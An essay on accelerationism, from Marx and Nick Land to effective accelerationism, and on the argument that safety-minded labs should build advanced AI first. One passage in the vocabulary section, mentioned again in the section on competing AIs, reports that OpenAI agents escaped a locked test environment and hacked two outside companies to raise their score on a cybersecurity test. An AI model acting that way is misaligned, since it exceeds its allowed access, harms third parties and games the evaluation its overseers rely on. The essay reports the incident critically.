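# Accelerationism and the argument for building advanced AI first

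## What accelerationism is, and what it means to build AI first

Accelerationism is a family of political views whose holders want to speed up the technological and economic processes already transforming society. They disagree about much else, including whether faster change will lead beyond capitalism or deeper into it. Since 2022, a movement in the technology industry has used the word for its view that developers should build artificial intelligence as fast as they can.

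The build-first argument also leads to building AI quickly, and it is easy to confuse with accelerationism. Its proponents think advanced AI is dangerous but is coming whatever any one developer does. They also think the people who build it first will have the most say in how safe it is, so careful people should be among them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic calls its own business a "calculated bet" of this kind. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused companies at the front than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

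### Four uses of the word

In philosophy, accelerationism is a line of thought that began in France around 1970. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether radicals should push the market to dissolve old ways of life further, instead of withdrawing from it. In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, developed this into a vision of capitalism accelerating until machine intelligence displaces humanity. Benjamin Noys, a critic of the tendency, popularised the name "accelerationism" in 2010. Left-wing writers then adopted it for their programme of using capitalist technology, especially automation, to move beyond capitalism.

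Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began in 2022 and whose followers want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible, with little regulation. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and many of whose members worry about AI. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used "accelerationism" in a similar sense, to mean "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Hyams (2026) quotes the manifesto in order to attack it in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*.

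"Accelerationism" is now also the name for an older political idea, that people who want a revolution should make present conditions worse because misery will bring it sooner. Someone who believes this might vote for a harsh economic policy because of the harm it will do. Andreessen expects acceleration to make life better, so the two ideas have little in common beyond wanting change to come faster.

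Finally, since the late 2010s neo-Nazi groups have used the word for a programme of terrorism meant to make society collapse. That use is not relevant to the argument over AI.

### The vocabulary of the argument over AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. The British government's 2023 definition, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) quotes, covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models". This standard rises as models improve, and a model that met it in 2023 now falls far short of it. People in the field call the companies that train frontier models frontier labs.

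Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whose essays come up throughout this debate, thinks ordinary progress will lead to AI smarter than people. His *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually surpass humans. Pinker, a psychologist, had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended this way, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what it learns from observation and experiment. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could ever be omniscient, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could beat people at nearly everything they do, which is all that superintelligence requires. Alexander's comparison of models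 doesn't show when AI will surpass people.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because developers train a model rather than write its aims into it line by line, and then test it to find out what it has learned. Anthropic concedes that its training is "still far from perfect" and that any given model could turn out to have harmful values. A case from July 2026 shows what can go wrong. OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents did this to raise their score on a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was using to measure their skill.

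Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A model writes code and runs experiments for the next model, the next model does both better, and the one after that arrives sooner. Dario Amodei, who has seen this process from inside as head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it is the main cause of a drastic speed-up that began around the summer of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison reports that by July, Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own coding tool, and OpenAI had used one of its models to cut the cost of running its systems by 20%. People are most frightened by the complete version, in which models train ever stronger models with no human involved, which Thompson (2026) explains for lay readers in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*.

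A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If a company's nearest rival will match the company's best current model in nine months, the company leads by nine months. It could stop improving its models, spend eight months on safety work and still be ahead. Recursive self-improvement could lengthen the lead if the leader's models speed up its research more than the follower's models speed up the follower's research. Amodei calls this the risk of a "runaway advantage" in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

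### Who builds frontier AI, and what it can do

The leading developers are two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which is run by Sam Altman and makes the GPT models. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the others will find it hard to catch up. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also build frontier models. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Hyams puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 percent and attributes much of the Chinese companies' progress to distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. Amodei nonetheless regards China as the country most likely to overtake the United States.

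As of December 2026, AI systems can do work that very few people can do, and some that nobody had managed. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with AI's proof in 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, for more than a century the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The same models are good enough at hacking to alarm governments. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. People who agree on all this still disagree about what comes next. Buterin describes one school that expects a change on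 the scale of the industrial revolution, with plenty left for humans to do, and another that thinks AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away.

### Speed as a goal and speed as a price

Critics often call the whole AI industry accelerationist. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed who now campaigns for AI regulation, calls accelerationism "the chief article of faith" among the industry's key leaders. Axios described Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration in the same report that quoted him on the possible need to "pace the rate of AI development". The label fairly describes what the companies do, since they all build more capable models as quickly as they can. It fits their stated reasons less well, and those reasons matter to anyone trying to persuade them.

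Accelerationists want speed for its own sake or trust what it will bring, whereas people who argue for building AI first see speed as a drawback. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competition pushes AI companies to adopt better safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that a race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He takes the admission to mean that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and points out that Amodei also grants that a company can push others to improve from second place. If so, at least some of the speed adds nothing that a slower company could not achieve.

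The two views would diverge if every developer in the world stopped building advanced AI and could prove it. An accelerationist would call that a disaster. Someone who held only the build-first argument would have no reason left to build, because that argument assumes AI is coming anyway. Few people rely on that argument alone. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed developers could make it safe. But the benefits would still be a reason to build after a worldwide halt, and Andreessen could agree with that reason.

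The main belief the two camps share is that nobody can stop the technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", and thinks its creation was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor. He also thinks that if one company declined to build powerful AI, others would build it "nearly as fast". Land and his circle at Warwick similarly saw a process too large for human decisions to affect, and were exhilarated by it. Accelerationists like Andreessen are less consistent about this. He warns that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, but the warning is only worth giving if people can slow AI down.

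Vitalik thinks the difference in motive hardly matters. He compares a jingoistic call to win the AI race with Alexander's gentler plan for careful companies to get there first, and concludes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". He is largely right while the race lasts. Both sorts of company train the strongest model they can, and an outsider could not tell them apart by their computing budgets alone. Their behavior diverges later, if the careful company gains a lead and uses it to work on safety while a rival catches up. A defender of building first therefore has to show that such a lead is likely and that the company would really give it up.

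### The range of positions

Five positions cover most of the ground, running from the most speed to the least:

- Accelerate freely: build and release AI as fast as possible, with little regulation.
- Build first: have careful developers reach the frontier before others do, and use the position to make AI safer.
- Pace: slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.
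- Pause conditionally: one company or country stops frontier development without waiting for the others, and starts again if they do not follow within some time.
- Stop unilaterally: stop, whatever anyone else does.

Pacing is easy to confuse with pausing. Thompson says Amodei has repeatedly called for a "global pause", but Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would need. They did not offer to slow down by themselves. In a passage that Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,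 they wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back.

The last position is usually called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", a name Alexander coined in an essay against it. Under his definition, which Zvi quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and safety-minded countries should restrict AI even if their rivals do not. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects that hardly anyone needs to defend something so absolute. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that the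 version worth debating is the conditional one, in which a company pauses training, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody joins it.

Alexander sorts the options differently, into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, the fallback in which safety-minded companies keep a lead and spend it on alignment. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Most people in the debate combine positions like this. Amodei wants to build at the frontier and to pace its advance. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical pseudonymous essay, infers a different combination from Anthropic's conduct, in which the company races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses there to spend its lead on alignment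 research, and then goes on to superintelligence. If CA23 is right, Anthropic and Irving both have a pause in mind but differ over how powerful AI should be when the pause begins.

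## The philosophical roots, from Marx to Nick Land

The earliest text that accelerationists usually claim is *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech Karl Marx gave in Brussels in January 1848. Britain had recently repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and free traders were promising workers cheaper bread. Marx replied that workers would gain nothing, because employers would cut wages as bread became cheaper. He cited the cotton industry, where a hand-loom weaver's weekly pay had fallen from 28 shillings to 5 between 1815 and 1843. Manchester had 1,088 cotton spinners in 1829 and only 448 in 1841, but those 448 tended 53,353 more spindles than the 1,088 had.

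Marx supported free trade despite his criticisms of it. In his view, tariffs preserve the old order, while free trade breaks it up, sharpens the conflict between workers and owners, and "hastens the social revolution". He argued partly that without tariffs to blame for their hunger, workers would see that their real enemy was the employer. Marx was betting that a harmful process would lead somewhere good if nobody held it back, but Britain kept free trade for the rest of the century and had no revolution.

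Ten years later, in a passage of his notebooks known as the "Fragment on Machines", Marx worked out how the process might undermine capitalism by itself. Mackay and Avanessian, in *#ACCELERATE#*, a 2014 anthology of the tradition, call it perhaps his most openly accelerationist writing. A craftsman uses a tool, but in a mechanised factory the machines set the pace, and the worker becomes a "conscious organ" of a system whose workings he doesn't understand. Companies install machines to use less labour, but Marx held that profit comes from labour, so the less they use, the weaker the basis of their own system becomes. The machines also free up time that could belong to everyone.

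Readers could draw two conclusions from the Fragment. One was that the left should want more machinery and plan to take it over, because machinery was outgrowing capitalism. The other was that there might be nobody left to take it over, because machinery already controlled the worker. Jacques Camatte, a French Marxist writing in the 1970s, drew the second conclusion. He argued that capital had absorbed people so completely that the crisis Marx expected would never come, and that the only remaining response was to leave industrial society. Nick Land later accepted much the same diagnosis but welcomed what it described.

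### Deleuze, Guattari and Lyotard

Accelerationism takes its name from a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. In May 1968, students and strikers had nearly brought down the French government before losing. The economist Samir Amin was advising poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether revolutionaries should instead go further into it and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Friedrich Nietzsche. Nietzsche had been writing about how Europeans were becoming more alike, which he thought people should hasten rather than resist.

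Deleuze and Guattari wanted to accelerate deterritorialization, their word for the loosening of people and things from the places, customs and meanings that held them. Suppose a family has farmed the same field for generations. Custom determines who inherits it, whom the children may marry and how much of the harvest the lord takes. Once the family can sell the field and the children can earn wages in a city, those customs no longer bind the land or the labour, and both can go to whatever use pays best.

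Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism dissolved old attachments more thoroughly than any earlier kind of society, but they also thought it kept replacing them with new ones, which they called reterritorialization. Children who leave the farm, for example, take on a mortgage in a suburb, come to see themselves as members of a nation, and buy bread with a picture of a farmhouse on the wrapper. In their famous passage, Deleuze and Guattari asked what would happen if the dissolving went further than capitalism could bear. They raised the idea tentatively, with a "perhaps", and gave little reason to expect that the result would be better.

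Jean-François Lyotard went further in *Libidinal Economy* (1974). He claimed that English workers in the industrial revolution had enjoyed the mines and foundries, including the ruin of their bodies and the loss of their village identities. This provocation seriously challenged Marxists, who often condemned the factory for damaging a whole and natural person whom revolution would restore. Lyotard denied that there was any such person to restore, because the workers' desires had become part of the factory system too.

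The cultural critic Mark Fisher later defended a milder version of Lyotard's claim, arguing that hardly anyone who complains about modern life wants to return to village life. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that people enjoyed the mines, since a miner may prefer wages to hunger and still hate the work. Lyotard himself came to call *Libidinal Economy*, where he made the claim, an evil book.

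### Nick Land's account of capital

Land and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at Warwick in the 1990s. Its staff and students mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels, jungle music and the occult, in essays that read like science fiction. Land's *Meltdown* describes an Earth captured by a "technocapital singularity", in which trade and technology accelerate each other until social order crumbles and "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". He writes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Governments, nations, families and even the individual self belong to what he calls the Human Security System, a set of defences that fails.

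"Meltdown" also contains something close to a forecast. Land lists ten dates at which the process passes a threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, the next is 128, and each gap after that is half the one before, down to a single year. If the halving went on forever, the gaps would add up to 512 years:

256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + … = 512

So an infinite number of thresholds would fit before 2012. Civilisation did not dissolve that year. The failed prediction shows how easily people can mistake a pattern in hand-picked dates for a law, though it doesn't refute the idea that change speeds up.

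Land's later essays replace the countdown with a mechanism based on feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When a room gets too warm, it turns the heating down, and the temperature returns to where it was. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land identifies deterritorialization with positive feedback and considers capitalism the strongest case of it. He keeps Deleuze and Guattari's account of how the market dissolves things but drops their view that it needs to rebuild them, and he regards anything that steadies the process as only a brake on it.

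In "Teleoplexy", written for Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, Land finds the loop inside investment. He borrows from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as a detour. A fisherman who stops fishing for a week to make a net goes hungry that week, but afterwards he catches more and has time to build a boat. Each improvement makes the next one easier. Because saving and toolmaking are parts of the same act, Land thinks the growth of capital and the growth of technology are one process, which he calls "techonomic".

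Land argues that capitalism has been turning into AI all along, and he starts from prices. Economists such as Friedrich Hayek had argued that markets process information, because a price sums up what many scattered buyers and sellers know. Land treats this as a primitive kind of thinking, which computerised financial markets have already begun to automate. In his account, investors profit from whatever raises productivity, so money goes first to machines that replace labour and then to machines that can improve themselves. This ends in an "intelligence explosion", in which the cycle of investment and improvement no longer needs people at any point.

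"Teleoplexy" is Land's word for the way means become ends in such a process. People build machines to serve some purpose, and before long improving the machines becomes the purpose. Samuel Butler explored a similar idea in his Victorian novel *Erewhon*, which imagined machines evolving with human help. Mackay and Avanessian take from the novel the idea that humans might be no more than pollinators for a machine civilisation, an idea Land means literally.

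The feedback between investment and technology is real, and Land saw very early that it would pull money towards AI. His claim that capital is an intelligence with no need of people is much harder to support. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's philosophy, grants that he describes real and important tendencies in capitalism, but finds contradictions in his work that cast doubt on capital's break from human subjectivity. One difficulty is that prices depend on bids, and so far the bidders have been people, or organisations and programs spending money on people's behalf. AI systems might one day own property and trade with each other for their own ends, but only if people allowed it or failed to prevent it, and Land hasn't shown that markets had to lead there.

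### The shrinking time to decide

Land's best-known statement of his position is "A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism", which the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted. It repeats the account of capitalism as a runaway circuit, with mankind as "its temporary host, not its master", and adds an argument about time that doesn't depend on the stranger parts of his philosophy.

Land argues that acceleration reduces the time available to think about each new problem, while people tend to assume that they will have as long as they had for the last one. Suppose a parliament needs three years to study a technology, draft a law and pass it. The law will be useful for a long time if the technology changes greatly every twenty years, but if it changes greatly every six months, the law will describe something that no longer exists when it takes effect, even though the parliament is no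 slower or more foolish than before. Land concludes that a public conversation about acceleration will begin "just in time to be too late", and that people who then insist on doing something have already missed their chance.

This is the strongest part of Land's work, and someone can accept it without believing that capital is alive. It depends on institutions being unable to learn to decide faster, though they sometimes do in wars and pandemics. It also depends on nobody being able to slow the thing they are deciding about. Land takes this for granted when he describes acceleration as a brake failure, but if people can still slow it, a shortage of time is a reason to do so.

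### Hyperstition

The CCRU's other lasting invention was hyperstition, a word it made from "hype" or "hyper" and "superstition". Unlike a superstition, which is a false belief, a hyperstition is an idea that becomes true partly because people who hold it act in ways that bring it about. Land defines it as a positive feedback circuit that includes culture as a component.

A bank run is the familiar example. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound that morning. Confidence can also help bring about success, as when investors who believe in a technology give it the money it needs. The CCRU was more interested in fiction. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) described a shared electronic world called cyberspace before most people had used a network, and some of its readers later built things that resembled it. The group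 hoped its own stories about a machine future would have the same effect.

Belief in a future can help bring it about, but belief alone isn't enough. No amount of conviction would have produced a perpetual motion machine, and most confident visions of the future don't come true. Hyperstition is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Land's thought. If believing in the coming singularity can help cause it, then disbelief, or a more attractive idea, should be able to hinder it. What people think would then have a large effect on a process that is supposed to continue regardless of them.

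### The left version and the question of steering

In May 2013 two younger writers, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, tried to reclaim accelerationism for the left. They believed that the financial crisis of 2008 had discredited the existing economic order and that the Occupy protests that followed had changed almost nothing. *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* begins with climate breakdown and governments' failure to respond, and calls for a future "that neoliberalism is inherently unable to generate". Srnicek and Williams thought capitalism had once developed technology faster than any other system but was now holding it back, so that people got slightly better phones when they might have had shorter working weeks.

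Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams accused Land of confusing acceleration with speed. They thought capitalism moved fast without getting anywhere, like a car on a circular track. Acceleration in their sense includes choosing a direction. They wanted the left to study economic modelling, build institutions with real authority, and use existing logistics and computing systems for new purposes. They had little patience with local protests and consensus meetings, which they called "folk politics".

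One of Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's models was Cybersyn, a project of Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile in the early 1970s. Factories sent daily production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which was meant to warn managers of trouble before it spread. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before it was finished, so no one learned whether a government could run an economy this way. In a later book, *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams dropped the word "accelerationism" and argued for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income for everyone.

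Land told the Guardian in 2017 that left-wing accelerationists made "a deep theoretical error" in thinking that self-propelling technology could be separated from capitalism. In an essay that year, he argued that anything that can consistently feed acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital". A left-wing programme would therefore either fail to accelerate or turn into capitalism.

This argument is weak because it depends on how Land defines capital. If a socialist state automated its industry faster than any private company and shared the proceeds equally, Land would have to call that capital. We would then learn nothing from the word about who owned the machines or what they were for, which is what Srnicek and Williams cared about.

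A better case for Land's conclusion comes from competition. If one country or company gives up some growth to pursue another goal, its rivals may outgrow it, and in time those that pursued growth alone will dominate. Steering would then fail even though any single player is free to try it. The argument is serious, but people can sometimes resist this pressure. Competitors sometimes agree on rules, a player with a large lead can give up some of it without falling behind, and countries with generous welfare states have stayed rich for decades.

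Land has conceded that people have more influence over the process than his slogans suggest. "Teleoplexy" says that states, corporations and research institutions will probably affect how it turns out, and that some of them might abort it. It also says that left accelerationists could capture a state and use it to disrupt the process, a prospect Land dismissed three years later. By the 2010s he was a leading writer of the Dark Enlightenment, a movement hostile to democracy and equality, and he favoured states run like companies because he thought democracies slowed technology down. He would have no reason for this preference if governments could not make a difference. The unconditional accelerationists, a small online group that he praised in 2017, were more consistent because they gave up on having a political programme.

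Others on the left agreed with Land about how acceleration works but not about whether it is good. *Critique of Accelerationism* compares the manifesto with the work of the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, who holds that acceleration by itself only makes capital stronger. Berardi proposed withdrawing into irony, art and a kind of therapy instead. That might well make life under capitalism more bearable, but it leaves control with those who already have it.

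### Noys's criticism and the reply

Benjamin Noys introduced the name "accelerationism" in 2010 and opposed the idea from the start. In the passage that introduced it, which the online archive Monoskop reproduces, he read Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard and the philosopher Jean Baudrillard as answering Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Their answer was to crash through the barrier by making capitalism more extreme. Noys called this an exotic form of *la politique du pire*, or "the worse the better", and called Land's position "Deleuzian Thatcherism". He also complained that accelerationists promise solutions that are always just out of reach, while the damage of pursuing them is immediate.

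Mackay and Avanessian called this a caricature. They said accelerationists side with the forces that freed people from feudalism and gave them new powers, and ask whether those forces depend on capitalism. Someone who wants to keep the technology but change its owners has no reason to hope for misery. This is a good defence of Srnicek and Williams, whose programme of shorter working hours and a basic income is plainly meant to improve life as soon as possible.

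That defence is a poor one for the tradition as a whole. Marx's vote for free trade, which Land's 2017 essay presents as an early case of accelerationism, depended on conflict getting worse before it got better. The anthology's editors have also disagreed on this point. One has called the idea of worsening capitalism's contradictions a misconception that no accelerationist author has held, while the other has said that all accelerationist thought rests on aggravating those contradictions to counter them.

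In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) writes that very few accelerationists seem to be left, if the word means people who hope technology will carry them past capitalism. Land had already said in 2017 that left accelerationism had collapsed back into ordinary socialist politics. Left accelerationists never controlled a government or a large company, so their decline shows that they failed to gain power, but leaves open whether power would have let them steer technology.

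### What the build-first argument inherits

The build-first argument has the same structure as the left version of accelerationism. Srnicek and Williams told the left to stop denouncing modern technology from the outside, because the people who master it will decide what it is for. Companies that build AI in the hope of making it safer reason similarly. They take part in AI development, gain enough skill and power to have influence, and try to change its direction.

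The manifesto and the careful AI developer differ over who should steer. The manifesto called for collective control over the economy, whereas the developer is a private company that has to raise money, sell products and keep up with its rivals while it steers. The better version of Land's argument from competition therefore applies more strongly to the company than to the manifesto, because a company that depends on the race for its income has less freedom to leave it than a government would.

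Proponents of building first share Land's belief that nobody can stop advanced AI, but for different reasons. Amodei's claim is about how rivals will behave, so evidence about rivals can support or undermine it, as a later section explains. Land's claim is about the nature of capital, and it is hard to say what evidence would change his mind. The belief about rivals can also work like a hyperstition. A company that is sure its competitors will build advanced AI has a reason to build it first, and when it does, those competitors become surer that their own rivals will build it too.

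Whether Land influenced the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind is an open question. The resemblance between their ideas and his can't settle it, since anyone who watches an arms race may come to feel that it can't be stopped. His best-documented admirer is an investor, Marc Andreessen, who lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, as Sobchak notes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. Effective accelerationists also adopted Land's phrase "technocapital singularity". The evidence for wider claims is weaker. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, reports that Conrad Flynn, a researcher of the occult, called Land "huge in Silicon Valley" on Tucker Carlson's podcast, which is evidence of fame more than of influence. An older Prospect profile, *Nick Land the alt writer*, likened the CCRU's ideas to Silicon Valley's taste for disruption but described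 Land as lacking access to powerful people.

The evidence of borrowing in the other direction is clearer. The mathematician I. J. Good had used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965. "Teleoplexy" lists a "friendly AI" and a "singleton" among the ways the process might be aborted. The first is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that shares human values, and the second is Nick Bostrom's for a single authority able to govern the world. Both men wrote about AI as a danger that people should bring under control, and Land treated their proposed safeguards as examples of what could go wrong.

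## Effective accelerationism and its political influence

Effective accelerationism began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. One of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. By then Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Verdon and his friends shared Nick Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they tried to derive the rest of their programme from physics.

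In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord argue that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy, and that people should help this along. Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they command. The astronomer Carl Sagan put the lowest full rank, Type I, at about 10^16 watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so its power use would have to grow roughly 500-fold to reach Type I.

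### The thermodynamic argument

The argument starts from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies matter that receives a steady supply of energy from outside, as the Earth's surface does from the Sun. England built on an equation by the chemist Gavin Crooks, which compares how likely a microscopic process is with how likely it is to run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the process gives off, and kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion at temperature T. A change that gives off heat equal to ten times kT is about 22,000 (e^10) times more likely than its exact reverse.

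England suggested that this could make lifeless matter look as if it had adapted to its surroundings. For example, a clump of molecules under a lamp absorbs light well in some shapes, and the absorbed energy can push it into a new shape. The clump then gives off the energy as heat, which makes the change hard to undo. After many such changes, it may end up in shapes that are unusually good at absorbing that light. England called this dissipative adaptation and proposed that it might help explain how life began.

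Jezos and bayeslord take this much further. They write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out energy is. Their first example is evolution, because living things that copy themselves use up energy faster. They argue that intelligence helps living things find more energy. They treat companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and say capitalism directs those resources to whichever are most useful to civilisation. They conclude that effective accelerationists follow the "will of the universe" when they help civilisation grow.

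The physics doesn't support the first step. Crooks's equation compares a process with its reverse, and a future of enormous energy use is not the reverse of a modest one, so the equation can't rank the two. England's later work also suggests a more complicated picture. In experiments with swarms of small flapping robots, he and his colleagues found that the swarms settled into the motions that jostled them least. Thermodynamics also doesn't determine how fast change happens. For example, diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, yet diamonds last for billions of years.

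Even if the universe did tend towards greater energy use, people would still need a reason to favour it. A reader made this point in a comment on the newsletter, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor tells her that her death is the will of the universe and describes the nutrients her body will return to the soil. The claim about soil could be true without giving her any reason to refuse treatment. Some of Verdon's followers reply that nobody can win a fight against the universe, but if so, no movement is needed to promote energy use.

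Jezos and bayeslord also change their terms partway through. They begin with matter that turns energy into entropy and end with civilisations that turn energy into "utility". These are different things, as a forest fire turns energy into entropy very quickly but does people little good. They need evidence that people who command more energy live better, and there is plenty of it, since industrial societies have longer lives and less poverty than the farming societies before them. But that is an argument from human welfare, so it supports a technology only as far as the technology helps people, and it could count against one that might kill them.

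### Andreessen's more human version

Andreessen rests his case mostly on welfare. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, which lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord as patron saints, he argues that technology lets people make more with less, so prices fall and people spend the savings on new wants, which creates new work. As Fortune (2023) reported, he thinks this "techno-capital machine" will spiral upward forever, and he imagines a human population of 50 billion.

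Andreessen envisions a future with 50 billion people, whereas Verdon might count it as success if machines replaced us. Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to leave the human body to reach the stars. They compare objectors with our species' ancestors, who would have prevented us from existing if they had feared their successors. They add that we needn't worry about machines that think without being conscious, because conscious ones will outcompete them, but they offer no evidence for this.

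Andreessen is less persuasive about his opponents. He names "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the enemies of progress, though he says he means bad ideas, not bad people. A reviewer at 404 Media replied that he was attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology as such. Most of his critics want a particular technology under particular rules, and two centuries of economic growth don't show whether those rules are wise.

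### Many competing AIs or one regulated AI

Effective accelerationists don't all dismiss the danger of AI, but they think markets will handle it better than governments will. Many of them expect AI to be safest when a large number of systems compete. They argue that no single system could then take over, rivals could expose or resist a dangerous one, and customers could leave a company whose AI harmed them.

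Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators rely on models far too simple for a chaotic economy, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. A market, they argue, can try many things at once and drop the failures. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness, and conclude that rules that make everyone behave alike would slow improvement.

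Fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at leaving descendants, and its nearest equivalent in a market is growth. Suppose two AI systems start with the same number of users. A cautious one doubles its users every year, while a reckless one, whose makers skip the slower tests, triples them. After five years the cautious system has grown 32-fold and the reckless one 243-fold, so the reckless one has 88 percent of the users. Selection has raised the average growth rate, as Fisher's theorem predicts, and left the average user less safe.

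Competition rewards safety when customers can see a danger and would suffer from it themselves. It rewards safety much less when the harm falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Having many competing systems may also protect us less than it seems to. Companies train their models by similar methods on similar data, so twenty systems could share a flaw.

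The fear behind the e/acc position is still reasonable, because whoever controlled the only powerful AI would have enormous power over everyone else. But regulation doesn't require limiting the world to one powerful AI. Airlines compete fiercely under common safety rules, and flying is one of the safest ways to travel. Vitalik Buterin's alternative, which a later section describes, also keeps power spread out while favouring technologies that defend people.

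### The cost of delay

Andreessen's most serious charge is that slowing AI down kills people. He compares today's medicine to the stone age and writes that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Murder is the wrong word, because a regulator who holds back a drug for testing isn't trying to kill anyone. But patients do die while they wait for a good drug, and they are easy to ignore because nobody can identify them afterwards. Whether the delay is justified depends on the benefits of waiting.

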